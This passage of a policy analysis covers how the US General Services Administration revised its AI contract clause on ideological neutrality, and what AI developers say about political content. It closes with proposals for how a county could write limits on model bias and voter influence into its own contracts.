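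The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, revised its standard contract clause for AI as it drafted it. The March 2026 draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of forbidden dogma, and the June draft dropped the example, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final version mostly abandons the language about unbiased principles and partisan judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty.

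This standard concerns content and avoids some arguments about what counts as ideology. But the government can test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and for any other factor it chooses. As a buyer, the government is entitled to set requirements, and many audits had found that models leaned left. Still, the diversity example shows how easily a rule about neutrality can favor one side, and a county that writes its own rule could make the same mistake in favor of either side.

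Developers' public statements are mostly about what their systems aim to do and what they say. OpenAI told AFP that ChatGPT is "trained not to favour candidates". Google said that Gemini's answers depend on users' prompts and don't necessarily reflect the company's views, which denies a political aim but doesn't commit Google to balanced answers. According to Fisher and colleagues, Anthropic instructed its models in early 2025 to avoid subjective political questions, an attempt to keep the content neutral by leaving some of it out. None of these commitments limits how much a system may influence voters.

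A county that wants such a limit will have to put it in its own contract. It could borrow a provision from the federal clause that gives contractors seven days to report any change that materially increases bias in a model's answers. It could also set a maximum gap between versions that differ only in order or wording, and require a new test on residents after every major update.
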